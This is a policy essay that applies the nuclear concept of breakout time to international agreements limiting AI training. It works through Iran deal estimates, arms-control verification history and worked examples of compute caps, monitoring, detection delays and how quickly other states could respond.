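# What AI breakout is measured to, and how much time other states would have to respond

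## Breakout time and its nuclear origin

In arms control, breakout is a party's move, open or secret, from keeping an agreement to acquiring what the agreement forbids. Breakout time is how long that move takes. Diplomats and analysts made the term familiar during negotiations over Iran's uranium programme, and people working on agreements to pause or limit artificial intelligence (AI) have since borrowed it. If a state leaves an AI pause and starts to race ahead, the other states will want to know how long they have to respond.

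Breakout time depends on the endpoint, which is the event it is measured to. A state that left the pause might start a forbidden training run within days, match the best AI from before the pause some time later, and need much longer to gain an irreversible lead. A government therefore can't interpret an estimate of "a year" without knowing which endpoint it refers to. The people who negotiated with Iran also had to choose an endpoint. They chose one that inspectors could measure, and critics attacked the choice for years.

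### What an AI agreement would cap

The frontier is the most capable AI at a given time. Developers reach it mainly by training, a very large computation that adjusts the billions of numbers inside a model (its weights) until the model performs well. Analysts measure a training run by its training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) it performs. Much of the progress in AI has come from using more compute, though better methods also let developers do more with the same amount.

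Chips differ in speed, so analysts convert a stock of them into H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100s with the same total computing power. The H100, a data-centre chip introduced in 2022, can carry out roughly 10^15 operations a second in the number format common in training. A party that runs 10,000 H100-equivalents at 40% of their top speed for 100 days (8.64 million seconds) performs 10,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 8.64 million, or about 3.5 × 10^25 FLOP. With ten times as many chips, it could do the same computation in about ten days if it could keep them all equally busy.

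A compute cap is an agreed limit on either the computation used to train a model or the chips that a party may hold. Other agreements would limit capability directly. *AI breakout time*, a September 2026 essay, lists several versions. States could freeze every company at its present level, let the laggards catch up with the leader and then halt everyone there, or define a dangerous capability and forbid progress beyond it. Much of the difficulty in choosing an AI endpoint arises because inspectors can't count capability the way they can count chips.

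### The nuclear clock

Natural uranium contains about 0.7% uranium-235, the isotope that a uranium bomb needs, and weapons-grade uranium contains around 90%. States enrich uranium with gas centrifuges, which spin uranium gas at great speed to separate the lighter uranium-235 from the heavier isotope. Breakout time, in the usual nuclear sense, is the time a state would need to produce enough weapons-grade uranium for its first bomb. It excludes the time needed to design, manufacture and assemble the weapon. Defense One's *How Quickly Could Iran Get a Nuclear Bomb?* (2020) justifies this narrow definition by calling the material "the long pole in the tent", meaning the part that takes longest.

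In its simplest form, breakout time is the amount of material still needed divided by the rate of production. The Washington Institute's *Iranian Nuclear Breakout* gives an example in which centrifuges could produce enough material for twelve bombs a year, so breakout would take one month if every machine ran perfectly. Breakout time depends on the number and type of centrifuges and, above all, on how much enriched uranium the state already has. Enrichment gets easier as it proceeds. Reaching 20% takes about 90% of the effort of reaching 90%, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Limits of Breakout Estimates in Assessing Iran’s Nuclear Program* (2020), so a state with a large stock at 20% has already done most of the enrichment work.

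The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons, officially defines "enough" as a "significant quantity". Its *Safeguards Glossary* (IAEA, 2022) describes this as roughly the amount at which the agency can no longer rule out that a state could make a nuclear explosive. The amount is 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium (20% or more), or 8 kg of plutonium. Both figures allow for losses in manufacture, and neither is a critical mass, the least amount that will sustain a chain reaction.

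The agency also estimates the conversion time, which is how long a state would need to turn each material into the metal parts of a weapon. It assumes that the state has every plant it needs, has tested the process (with dummy parts, for instance), and has already made and tested the non-nuclear components. In the 2001 edition of the glossary, the IAEA used these estimates to set deadlines for its inspectors. The time between a diversion and its detection should roughly match the conversion time.

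| Starting material | Significant quantity | Conversion time | Detection goal (2001) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, as metal | 8 kg plutonium or 25 kg uranium-235 | 7–10 days | One month |
| The same, as oxides or other unirradiated compounds | As above | 1–3 weeks | One month |
| The same, inside irradiated reactor fuel | As above | 1–3 months | Three months |
| Uranium below 20% | 75 kg uranium-235 | 3–12 months | One year |

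The goals match the ranges only loosely. Each goal is at or above the top of its range, and the goal for metal is far above it. A state that took highly enriched metal the day after a monthly inspection could finish the parts nearly three weeks before the next one. Even where a goal equals the top of its range, other states would have almost no time to respond, because inspectors could meet the goal and still find the diversion on the day the parts are ready, when only assembly and any later steps remain. The goals are deadlines for finding a violation, and they include no time to confirm it, decide on a response and carry it out.

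These goals are also less strict than fixed deadlines. The 2001 edition allowed inspectors longer goals in states where the agency had found no sign of undeclared material, and the agency has since moved towards a separate plan for each state. The section on safeguards concepts in the 2022 edition has no general monthly or yearly goals. It also changes the definition of detection time from the longest delay the agency would accept to the time available for detecting a step towards a weapon.

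### The one-year standard

The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran (the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action) turned breakout time from an estimate into a design target. In February 2015, FPRI's *Seven Problems with John Kerry's Iranian Nuclear Clock* reported that the US Secretary of State had promised to lengthen it from "about two months" to "a minimum of a year". Two months later, Iran and six powers (China, France, Germany, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) agreed on a framework in Lausanne. The White House's *Parameters for a Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action* defined breakout time as the time to acquire enough fissile material for one weapon, and put Iran's at two to three months. The framework would extend that to at least one year, for at least ten years.

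The limits on equipment were meant to achieve that breakout time. Iran would cut its installed centrifuges from about 19,000 to 6,104, all of them first-generation, and only 5,060 would enrich uranium. It would also cut its stock of low-enriched uranium from about 10,000 kg to 300 kg, enriched to no more than 3.67%. When the White House explained the final deal, it again said that breakout time would increase from two or three months to at least a year during the first decade.

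In January 2019, US intelligence assessed that Iran's compliance with the deal had lengthened its breakout time from "a few months to about one year" (quoted in Arms Control Association, 2021). The United States had already withdrawn in 2018, when the White House complained that the deal was "at best delaying" Iran's ability to pursue nuclear weapons, which is true of any limit meant to lengthen breakout time. Iran began to exceed the deal's limits in May 2019. The Arms Control Association reported that by June 2020, estimates of Iran's breakout time had dropped to between three and six months.

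*Misleading Spin on Centrifuges*, a Belfer Center blog post written before the deal was final, identified three assumptions behind the one-year figure: that Iran could use only about 5,000 centrifuges, that it would start with no more than 300 kg of low-enriched uranium, and that a bomb would take a full significant quantity. The post argued that President Obama had greatly exaggerated the gain in breakout time. The third assumption is open to doubt, since experienced nuclear states have built warheads with less material, but the Arms Control Association judged that a state that had never built a bomb would probably need the full amount or more. At least some of the inputs could be tested, and the United States reportedly ran a set of Iran's first-generation centrifuges to check its assumptions about their performance.

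### Material for a bomb, a bomb, or an arsenal

A bomb's worth of weapons-grade uranium leaves the centrifuges as a gas. Iran would then have to turn the gas into powder and the powder into a metal core, assemble explosives around the core, and fit the device into the nose of a missile. *Missing the point on Iran's nuclear breakout time* (2015), by the conflict-prevention organisation Crisis Group, estimates that these steps would take a further 6 to 18 months. A cautious state would also want to test one device, so it would need enough material for two, which would double the enrichment time. Enriching enough uranium for a small arsenal would take several times as long as for one bomb.

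By those numbers and the deal's one-year figure, Iran would have material for one bomb after 12 months and, if weapons work began only then, a first deliverable weapon after 18 to 30 months. At a constant rate of enrichment, producing enough material to test one device and keep another would take about 24 months, and producing enough for five weapons would take about five years. People who agreed about Iran's centrifuges could therefore give very different breakout times, depending on which endpoint they used. A leaked Israeli assessment of June 2020 similarly estimated six months for the material and about two years for the bomb.

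Security scholar Jim Walsh wrote in *A misconception that could scuttle nuclear talks with Iran* (2014) that the standard practice of defining breakout by a single bomb "makes little practical sense". Brookings' *Iranian breakout timelines in a comprehensive deal* argued from deterrence theory that a state with one rudimentary device is in the most precarious position, because it has become a target for a pre-emptive strike and cannot yet strike back. On this view, a rational government would not rush to produce enough material for just one bomb, so this measure of breakout time describes something no government is likely to do. Iran's record gives the critics some support. According to Crisis Group, Iran's nominal breakout time had been under six months for four years, and it had not made a dash for a bomb.

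The critics also objected that breakout time measures capacity but not intent. Because it makes production of the first 25 kg look like the deadline for stopping the state, it can become an argument for bombing, the Arms Control Association warned. Crisis Group added that breakout time applies to plants under inspection, while a state that wanted a weapon would more probably "sneak out" through a secret one.

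The reply to the critics is that enrichment is the only part of a breakout that others can reliably monitor. François Nicoullaud, a former French diplomat, had made several of the critics' points in 2014, and The National Interest's *Iran Talks* (2014) conceded that he was technically right that enriched uranium is not a weapon. But enrichment plants are big, hard to hide and open to inspectors, whereas a state can develop a warhead or a missile in secret. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Response to Bulletin Iran article* adds that many of the steps in building a weapon involve no weapons-grade material, and a state can take them before or during enrichment. Most of the extra 6 to 18 months may therefore have passed before the breakout period begins. The Washington Institute noted that opinions on Iran differed by about that much, as some analysts expected two more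 years of work on a bomb and others suspected that most of it was already done.

The reply seems right for setting a deadline. A government can't plan on months it can't observe, and the IAEA takes the same position in its conversion times, which assume that every other component is ready. The material figure was a poor forecast of when Iran would have a usable weapon, but politicians who spoke of "time to a bomb" used it as one.

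The confusion has continued since the deal ended. In May 2026 The Express Tribune (2026) reported a US intelligence estimate of the time Iran would need both to produce the uranium and to build the bomb. Before the war of June 2025 the estimate was three to six months, and after American strikes on Iran's nuclear sites it was nine months to a year. i24NEWS's *Iran's nuclear timeline remains one year despite US-Israeli air campaign* covered the same estimate, from Reuters, as Iran's "breakout" timeline, although the 2015 negotiators had used an earlier endpoint. That August, Ynet's *Five months into US-Israeli strike campaign, Iran's nuclear program remains a threat* reported that Iran's stock of 60% uranium could yield material for nine or ten weapons "within weeks". The two figures are compatible, since one is for material and the other for a finished bomb. The shorter one also depends on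 working centrifuges, and the strikes had destroyed or badly damaged all three enrichment plants known to be operating.

The material endpoint was preferred because inspectors could see it, but they can measure it only while they have access. Inspectors are supposed to verify Iran's enriched stock every month, according to JNS's *IAEA ‘can’t provide any information’ on Tehran’s enriched uranium* (June 2026), which matches the 2001 goal for this kind of material. Iran has shut them out of the relevant sites since the strikes of June 2025. In November 2026 they still could not establish where its 440.9 kg of near-weapons-grade uranium was, or what state it was in, according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*.

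### Where the comparison with AI fails

*AI breakout time* proposes applying the Iran deal's design to AI, with a target longer than one year. The comparison has some merit because both technologies depend on a scarce physical input, enriched uranium for nuclear weapons and advanced chips for AI. The chip supply chain is, if anything, easier to monitor. A single Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, and it builds only about 60 of these machines a year, according to the essay.

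The essay also identifies the most serious difference, which is that AI can speed up AI research. A better model leaves a developer with less work to do, and it can also speed up that work by helping to write code, run experiments and refine training methods. A stock of half-enriched uranium reduces the work left for a state, but it does not make the centrifuges turn any faster.

Invented numbers can illustrate how this affects breakout time. Suppose an agreement permits AI that is 60% of the way to some danger point, and a violator would need eight months to get from 60% to 80%. At constant speed, the remaining 20% would take another eight months, so breakout would take 16 months. If the agreement permitted 80% from the start, breakout would take eight. But if the better AI halves the time needed for the second stretch, those totals fall to 12 months and four. Raising the limit from 60%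 to 80% therefore cuts breakout time by half at constant speed and by two-thirds with the acceleration. The essay asserts that AI progress accelerates in this way but does not measure by how much, and until someone measures it, simple division will not give a breakout time.

The 2015 deal also had a different starting point, because it bound a state that had never built a bomb, whereas an AI agreement would begin with frontier models already trained and a large, poorly monitored stock of existing chips. Breakout time would also shrink even while everybody complied. In *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), Gan models a pause during which computing power keeps growing, and the time a follower would need to catch up falls towards zero.

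AI also has no agreed significant quantity. The 25 kg figure is partly a convention, and people dispute it, but it rests on physics that does not change, and a recognised agency publishes it. An equivalent for AI would be the amount of training compute at which nobody could rule out a dangerous system. Better training methods would keep lowering that amount, and one leaked technique could lower it suddenly. No agency has the authority to set the number. Koopmanschap and Barten, in *Is a pause enforceable?*, compared eight proposals for verifying an AI treaty and had to list the FLOP thresholds proposal by proposal.

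Nuclear breakout time is measured to the point when a state has one bomb's worth of uranium. AI breakout time could be measured to any of four kinds of endpoint. The first is a limit set by the pause itself, reached when the violator either passes the compute cap or matches the frozen frontier, the most capable AI that existed when the pause began. The second is a named dangerous capability in the violator's AI, such as giving effective help with a biological weapon. The third is automated AI research, when AI systems do the work of improving AI with little or no human labour. The fourth is a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough for the violator to dominate all rivals whatever they then did.

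## What other states need time for

A breakout estimate covers only the time the violator needs. Before other states can stop the violator or reduce what it gains, someone must detect a sign of the violation. Analysts must then confirm that it is real and attribute it to a particular state, since a suspicious data centre may belong to a private company or serve a foreign customer. Governments must then choose a response and carry it out, and the response must take effect. Even a ban on chip sales that comes into force the day it is signed may not slow the violator for months.

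The detection delay is the time from the start of the violation to the first finding that others can act on. The response time covers everything after that finding, until the response works. A response is timely if

detection delay + response time < breakout time.

The detection window is breakout time minus response time, and it marks the latest moment at which a finding is still useful. Warning time is breakout time minus detection delay, which is the time other states have left when they discover the violation. Response time can be shorter than the sum of its steps because the steps can overlap. For example, a government can draft sanctions while its analysts are still checking satellite pictures.

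### A worked example

Suppose a state secretly starts to equip a data centre for a forbidden training run, and other states find out after five months. They need one month to confirm the finding, two to decide on a response, and four to carry it out and see it take effect. Their response time is seven months, so the response takes effect twelve months after the violation began. These figures and the breakout times in this table are invented.

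| Endpoint | Breakout time | Warning time | Detection window | Response arrives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passing the compute cap | 6 months | 1 month | None | 6 months late |
| Matching the frozen frontier | 10 months | 5 months | First 3 months | 2 months late |
| A named dangerous capability | 14 months | 9 months | First 7 months | 2 months early |
| Automated AI research | 18 months | 13 months | First 11 months | 6 months early |

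In the fifth month, every government has the same evidence, but they can disagree about whether monitoring worked. A government that worries about the dangerous capability can say that it did, while one that measures breakout to the frozen frontier can say that it failed.

Only a faster response could have protected the compute cap in this example. The violator passes the cap after six months and the response takes seven, so better monitoring would not have been enough even if it had found the violation on the first day. If the governments had agreed beforehand what to do, they might decide in two weeks and act in two months, which would cut the response time to three and a half months. They would then have been in time for the frozen frontier, and they could also have protected the cap if they had found the violation within about ten weeks.

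Saving a month at any step shortens the total by a month, but the drawbacks depend on the step. Faster detection usually means more intrusive monitoring, and a faster decision means acting on weaker evidence.

### Effective verification

American officials have applied much the same test, called "effective verification", since the 1980s. In 1988 the Senate was considering the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, in which the United States and the Soviet Union gave up ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km. Ambassador Paul Nitze told the Foreign Relations Committee that if the other side broke the limits "in any militarily significant way", the United States should be able to detect it early enough to respond and "deny the other side the benefit of the violation". The committee quoted him in *Senate Executive Report 111-6*, its 2010 report on New START, a treaty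 that limited American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons until it expired in February 2026. In a letter in the same report, the Defense Secretary also asked for a margin, writing that the United States should be able to detect and respond to a violation "well before" it threatened American security.

Nitze's definition does not require inspectors to catch every small breach, and it counts a response as effective only if it takes away what the violator gained. Applying it requires deciding what is "militarily significant". But when the Senate reviewed the first START treaty in 1992, the Joint Chiefs of Staff declined to state how many secretly deployed missiles would matter. The treaty allowed each side 6,000 warheads. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Capability of the United States to Monitor Compliance With the Start Treaty* (1992) criticized the chiefs for not specifying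 which types and levels of cheating would be significant, preferably before the intelligence agencies worked out how Russia might cheat. Without a specified level, nobody could calculate how long a violator would take to reach it. Officials called the treaty effectively verifiable largely because they thought the former Soviet states were neither able nor inclined to cheat.

By 2010 the Pentagon had a stronger argument. Even if Russia deployed warheads above the New START limits, American submarines at sea would survive an attack and could retaliate, so the extra warheads would gain Russia little. The United States also kept spare warheads that it could load onto its own missiles and bombers. It could therefore tolerate fairly slow detection.

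Smith, a former Senate intelligence staff member who had analysed the treaty, objected in *Verification After the New START Treaty* (2020) that New START counted the warheads actually on a missile, not the number it could carry. Russia could legally test a missile with many warheads, deploy it with one, and store the rest for a crisis. There would be no violation to detect until it began loading the stored warheads. The Senate had required the president to certify that American monitoring would give "timely warning" of any Russian preparation to break out, and the president had done so in the White House's *Message to the Senate on the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty* (2011). Smith suggested that readers of the classified intelligence estimate might find the certification surprising.

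An AI agreement could have the same weakness. If it capped training runs but let states build large data centres for permitted work, a state could build them legally and then violate the agreement by changing what the chips compute. Breakout time counted from that change might be very short.

The Pentagon's reason for calm may not apply to AI either. A few hundred extra warheads made little difference to a country that could already retaliate, but nobody has shown that a few extra months of AI progress would matter as little. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, points out that some nuclear agreements rest partly on parity and mutual vulnerability, and that an AI race that might end in a lasting monopoly may offer no comparable basis for restraint.

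### Detection without a plan

In 1960 the strategist Fred Iklé argued in a RAND memorandum, *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements*, that the risk of detection will deter a violator only if it fears that the consequences will outweigh its gains. He developed the point in a January 1961 *Foreign Affairs* article, "After Detection—What?". A violator, he wrote, will study how to escape the penalty as well as detection, and inspection will not deter it if it thinks it can "discourage, circumvent, or absorb our reaction".

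*Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"* (Roberts, 2001) summarises why Iklé expected little from most of the possible reactions. He thought people around the world would soon forget a violation. Economic and political sanctions would frighten cautious violators more than adventurous ones, and would be hard to keep up because the injured country would not want to put its other policies at risk. Iklé therefore thought military measures would have to back the sanctions. He divided these measures into restorative ones, which return the military balance to what it was before the agreement, and punitive ones, which leave the violator worse off than if it had complied.

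A calculation shows why Iklé distrusted purely restorative measures. Suppose a successful violation is worth 100 to the violator, and other states catch four violations in five. If they respond only by restoring the old balance, the violator gains 20 on average and is never worse off than when it started. Iklé described this as "heads you lose, tails we're even". If the other states also impose a penalty greater than 25 whenever they catch a violation, the violator can expect to lose by cheating.

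Punishing a violation also burdens the states that do it. Iklé said that states wanting to deter violations must be visibly ready to spend more on defence and to risk a sharper arms race. That burden could be especially heavy in AI, because a punitive counter-build would mean racing towards the systems that the agreement was meant to prevent, and a violator might doubt that anyone would go through with it. Restoring the old balance would also be hard, since closing a data centre does not delete copies of a model stored elsewhere or make engineers forget what they learned.

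Forty years after Iklé's article, Roberts found that states had set up much that Iklé had not foreseen, including standing commissions for disputes, inspectorates, and a role for the UN Security Council as the last resort. But governments still found it difficult to act together. Many of America's allies no longer trusted its evidence, partly because the United States had failed to convince them in the 1980s that the Soviet Union and its proxies were using chemical and biological weapons in Asia. Governments also tended to ignore violations that did not threaten them. Middle Eastern states showed little interest in North Korea's nuclear programme, and East Asian states showed little in Iraq's. The Carnegie Endowment (2009) likewise said the main weakness of the effort to stop the spread of nuclear weapons was enforcement, by which it meant building a consensus in the Security Council for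 robust action.

How far this applies to AI depends on what governments think the danger is. If they believe a forbidden system could harm everyone, including the state that trains it, a coalition should be easier to form. If they think the violator would benefit and mainly one rival would lose, most may leave that rival to deal with it.

States can always choose to do nothing. The National Institute for Public Policy's *Securing Compliance With Arms Control Agreements* examined Iklé's question through four historical cases, looking for responses that ranged from inaction and accommodation to sanctions and military action. When the Soviet Union broke the Biological Weapons Convention, the United States could do little except publicise the evidence and prepare for possible biological attacks in wartime, according to the Senate committee's New START report.

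### How long governments have taken

The dispute over Russia's 9M729, a ground-launched cruise missile, shows separately how much time the United States needed to detect a violation and how much it needed to respond. According to Smith, Russia was already laying the groundwork for the missile in 2010, while the Senate debated New START without knowing about it. The Obama administration raised its concerns in meetings with Russia from 2013, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* (2018). In 2014, the administration accused Russia of testing a banned missile. It did not call a meeting of the Special Verification Commission, the INF Treaty's forum for such disputes, until October 2016.

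In early 2017 a senior American officer said that Russia had begun to deploy the missile. The Trump administration spent that year reviewing the treaty and announced its response on 8 December. The response included research on an American intermediate-range missile, which the treaty allowed as long as nobody flight-tested it (The Moscow Times, 2018). In October 2018 President Trump declared that the United States would leave the treaty, and the United States later gave Russia 60 days to comply (Space War, *US gives Russia 60 days to comply with nuclear treaty*). By the end of 2018, according to the US Director of National Intelligence, Russia had fielded several battalions of the missile.

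If deployment is the endpoint, the United States had at least three years' warning. It knew enough to complain in 2013, and Russia began deploying around the start of 2017. Despite this early detection, the first American military measure, a research programme, came only after deployment had started.

Secrecy made it harder to establish whether Russia had violated the INF Treaty. The Heritage Foundation's *Russian Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces* describes how the United States withheld details to protect its intelligence sources, and how Russian officials used the lack of detail to deny the charge. Some Americans wanted to retaliate by leaving the INF Treaty or other treaties, but *How to Respond to Russia's INF Treaty Violation* (Acton 2014) argued that the United States had better options.

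Confirming cheating can take months even with inspectors on site. Under New START, American inspectors could check the warheads on one missile at each of up to ten base inspections a year. The Senate committee conceded that a single missile with more warheads than declared would hardly prove systematic cheating, although several might. At ten evenly spaced inspections a year, three more would have taken about three and a half months.

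Three older cases, as they are usually told, mostly point the same way. American satellites had found a large Soviet radar near Krasnoyarsk by mid-1983. The radar broke the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty because it stood deep inside the country. Moscow admitted the violation in the autumn of 1989, about six years later. In August 2002 an Iranian opposition group revealed the undeclared enrichment site at Natanz, and the Security Council imposed its first sanctions in December 2006, more than four years later. Syria is the exception. Israel obtained photographs of a secret reactor there in the spring of 2007, decided alone to bomb it, and did so that September, about half a year later, although the reactor had been under construction for several years.

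An agreement designed for a breakout time of one or two years would fail, even with instant detection, if states took four to six years to respond to an AI violation. They would probably respond faster than that. The Krasnoyarsk radar had little military value, and the Senate committee thought the Soviet Union had probably built it there to avoid the cost of a lawful site. Governments may take years when they have them, but the Syrian case suggests that a government that sees a deadline can act within months. The long delays show that finding a violation is not enough to make governments decide on a response, but they don't show how quickly governments could decide about AI.

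The cases are an even weaker guide to how quickly anyone would detect an AI violation, because they include only violations that came to light. As Smith remarks of arms control generally, "we've never found anything successfully hidden". The cases also involved radars, missiles and nuclear plants, which are distinctive, whereas a state that misused an existing data centre might not build anything new.

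### What outsiders could see

A state that lacks enough chips in the right place has to move some. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) recommends tracking chips rather than hunting for secret data centres. The supply chain is narrow, so monitors can count chips where companies make them and check that they stay where their owners declared them. Inspectors could begin with site visits and cameras. Chips that report their own location would need better protection against tampering. Missing chips could give a very early but ambiguous warning, since a smuggler might be selling them to ordinary commercial customers.

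Building a data centre requires land, power, cooling and network equipment, much of which is visible in satellite images before any training begins. But a violator can avoid this signal by using existing sites, or weaken it by dividing the work among several smaller ones. Scher and Thiergart think monitors may have to watch fairly small data centres, because groups of about 5,000 chips could together carry out a large training run.

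Training leaves evidence before the model is finished. Daley describes a large training run as a reasonably visible industrial event that needs chips, power and coordination, but it is hard to distinguish from permitted work. Scher and Thiergart doubt that outside measurements, such as power use, would be enough if a state were trying to deceive. They suggest that data centres record what their chips do, and that inspectors check these records until the unexplained chip-hours are too few for a forbidden run.

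This accounting can miss a large run spread across many sites. A site with the 10,000 H100-equivalents of the earlier example performs about 3.5 × 10^25 FLOP in 100 days. If inspectors can explain 95% of that work, the unexplained part could hide up to 1.7 × 10^24 FLOP. Across a hundred such sites, a violator could hide up to 1.7 × 10^26 FLOP, if it could combine the unexplained work into one run. Scher and Thiergart also caution that most of the methods they survey need years of research and development before anyone could use them.

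Other states may detect use of the finished model through new products, cyberattacks or unusually fast research. By then the violator has passed the compute cap and may have matched the frozen frontier. Daley says a system that catches a forbidden run only after the state has trained and copied the model provides "information, not a warning". That is right for endpoints reached through training alone. But if the violator still needs many months of work with the model to automate AI research or gain a decisive lead, even late detection could leave time to respond.

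Some progress might produce no signs of training for other states to detect. Daley notes that reasoning models can gain abilities without another training run when their operators give them more computing power during use. Whistleblowers could help because they can reveal a violation at any stage, including one that leaves no trace outside the building.

### Diplomacy, sanctions and chip cut-offs

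Diplomacy can begin on the day of the finding, and it works best on disputes that neither side intended. The commission that handled compliance under the first START treaty issued 55 agreements in 15 years, and it dealt with disputes over matters such as inspection procedures and how to destroy weapons properly. A state that broke an AI agreement deliberately would have a strong reason to prolong the talks, since each month would use up the others' warning time. Governments can limit the loss by setting a deadline, as the United States did with its 60 days in the INF dispute, but a deadline is useful only if they have already prepared what they will do when it passes.

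Sanctions require a coalition and then take time to have an effect. Cutting off chip supplies is more direct, but it stops only new deliveries. Suppose a violator has 100,000 chips, receives 10,000 more each month, and needs 1.2 million chip-months of work to reach its endpoint. It would take about 8.4 months if deliveries continued, and 12 months if other states cut them off on the first day. If they cut them off after five months, it would take about 8.8 months, a delay of only about 12 days. A cut-off would not delay a violator that had already stockpiled every chip it needed.

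Cutting off chips that are already installed would work much faster. Under some proposals, the parties would jointly hold keys to one another's AI infrastructure, so any of them could halt development by withholding its key. No such system exists on the scale an agreement would need, and chips outside it would keep working.

### Force and defence

An air strike takes hours, but preparing it and deciding to launch it take much longer. In the Syrian case, this took about half a year. Force may also cause only a limited delay. The strikes on Iran's nuclear sites added only about six months to the American estimate of how long Iran would need to build a bomb. Sabotage might take longer to prepare than an open attack, because the saboteur must first gain access.

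Defensive preparation means making the forbidden AI less harmful once it exists. If the AI could attack computer networks, governments would repair software and isolate critical equipment. If it could help make a biological weapon, they would need detection, protective equipment, vaccines and treatments. Some repairs take days, while building up medical supplies can take years. A big advantage of defence is that governments can start before they know who broke the agreement, or whether anyone did, and they don't need the violator's cooperation.

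### Counter-build and the notice period

The time needed for counter-build can be estimated from actual construction times. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, uses them to decide how much notice a state should have to give before withdrawing from an agreement that caps training compute. He imagines a state outside the agreement that was far behind, has now acquired enough chips for a training run at the permitted limit, and is starting to build its data centres. The members want to stay ahead.

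Finke assumes that the limit is roughly what one American data centre contributes to a current frontier run. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took around four months. The fastest planned schedule for a gigawatt-scale site (one that draws about as much power as a large nuclear reactor produces) is 12 months. He recommends a notice period of four months, which is at the 28th percentile of notice periods in 86 international agreements. A member that gave notice on the day the outsider began building would be free to exceed the limit at about the time the outsider's site was ready. With a year's notice, it might have to wait another eight months.

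Finke says the recommendation holds only if the members have no reliable way to predict or prevent the outsider's expansion and construction does not become faster. The notice period could be longer if monitoring gave the members a year's warning of new data centres, but four months would be too long if builders learned to finish in two.

The notice period also gives members four months' warning before a state that withdraws openly may legally exceed the cap. If they need a new gigawatt site to keep up, they will finish it eight months after the notice period ends, even on the fastest planned schedule. A state that breaks the agreement secretly gives no notice, so the others have only the warning their monitoring provides.

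Four months is also only the time needed to construct a building and its equipment. A government starting from nothing would have to decide to build, obtain the chips, construct the facility, and then train a model. A 100-day training run would bring the total to more than seven months, not counting the time to make the decision or buy the chips.

States that already have large data centres could move much faster. If an agreement capped the size of training runs but let the chips continue with other work, a government could reassign them to a larger run. With 100,000 H100-equivalents at 40% of top speed, it could perform about 10^26 FLOP in 30 days without building anything. This resembles the spare warheads that the United States kept under New START, and it has the same drawback, since chips that let a state respond within a month would also let it break out within a month. The Senate committee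 recognised in 2010 that Russia was very sensitive to America's spare warheads and might improve its own ability to expand in reply. Smith complained that such reserves encourage both sides to load their missiles in a crisis.

### Agreements that provide only warning

If the main purpose of monitoring is to give other states time to respond, states might agree to monitoring without a cap. Daley examines an agreement under which the United States and China could both continue to develop AI, but would have to declare in advance any training run above a set amount of compute and let monitors observe it. The violation would be an undeclared run above that threshold.

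This arrangement is attractive because each side gives up less. Neither has to trust the other to stay under a limit, and both face a smaller risk of surprise. A state that learned of a rival's run could also respond faster than under a cap, because large declared runs would be legal and it could start its own without first withdrawing from an agreement. It would still need chips and time to train, so the advance notice would have to be long enough to allow for both.

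Daley thinks such a bargain is plausible if both sides expect development to continue, neither expects a small lead to become a lasting monopoly, and an emergency race would do more harm than concealment would do good. The agreement is hardest to get when a large enough lead would be decisive. The laggard would then want it most, but the leader would have little reason to join, because warning its rival would weaken its own advantage.

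Monitoring creates a further obstacle because records that show whether a run is above the threshold can also reveal how quickly a country can mobilise its chips and which sites do military work. A government that fears this will restrict access. The restrictions leave more doubt about compliance, which opponents of the agreement can use to demand more intrusive monitoring. Daley proposes designing monitoring to disclose as little as possible beyond compliance and jointly testing how much it leaks, though he expects this only to slow the cycle.

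Even this modest agreement would need an answer to Iklé's question. Daley wants reports during training, a rapid procedure for challenging suspicious activity, and gradually increasing consequences, such as extra inspections or the loss of market access. The parties would agree in advance what counts as a serious breach and what its consequences are, which should help them decide faster when one occurs. The value of the warning would still depend on who received it, because a state with idle data centres could start a counter-build at once, while a state without chips would have to rely on defence or on its allies.

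## Passing the compute cap or matching the old frontier

A violator can pass the compute cap long before it matches the frozen frontier, the best AI from before the pause. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that wants states to halt the development of superintelligent AI, has drafted an agreement whose cap is 1/500 of the largest published estimate of the compute used in a training run as of September 2025. A big data centre could pass that cap in hours but still need months to match the frontier.

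### Why MIRI's draft counts FLOP

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a ban on training any model with more than 10^24 FLOP. Models from before the agreement would stay in use, but nobody could put more than 10^23 FLOP into training them further. Developers would have to report any run above 10^22 FLOP in advance, and American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve it. Any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s would have to be in a monitored facility. On optimistic assumptions, 16 H100s would take about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP and about two years to reach 10^24, so one small hidden cluster would be of little use for a forbidden run.

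MIRI's example international agreement limits training compute, though MIRI would have preferred to limit capability itself. A developer finds out what a model can do only after training it, when a dangerous model may already exist. A run's FLOP can be estimated before it starts, and monitors can check the total by watching the chips. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* adds that training compute tracks the cost of a model and, roughly, its capability. It also acknowledges that better data or methods can make a small run more useful than a large one, that nobody knows well how much capability comes from compute spent after the main training run, and that the rules for counting FLOP still have gaps.

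MIRI deliberately set the cap low, mainly because nobody knows how much compute a superintelligence, or an AI that could automate research, would need. Training methods would also improve in the one or two years before such an agreement took effect, and MIRI thinks current models may already be close to some dangerous capabilities. A run of 10^24 FLOP costs about a million dollars. DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120b, two freely downloadable models from 2025, each took four or five times as much compute. If the cap proved wrong, the head of the agreement's technical body could change it immediately for thirty days, but keeping the change longer would require approval from the United States and China.

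The right level for a cap also depends on its purpose. To stop all further progress, which someone worried about jobs might want, a cap has to keep every new model below the old frontier. A cap meant only to prevent superintelligence could be set anywhere safely below the danger point. MIRI has this second aim, but it recommends staying below the old frontier because nobody knows where the danger point is.

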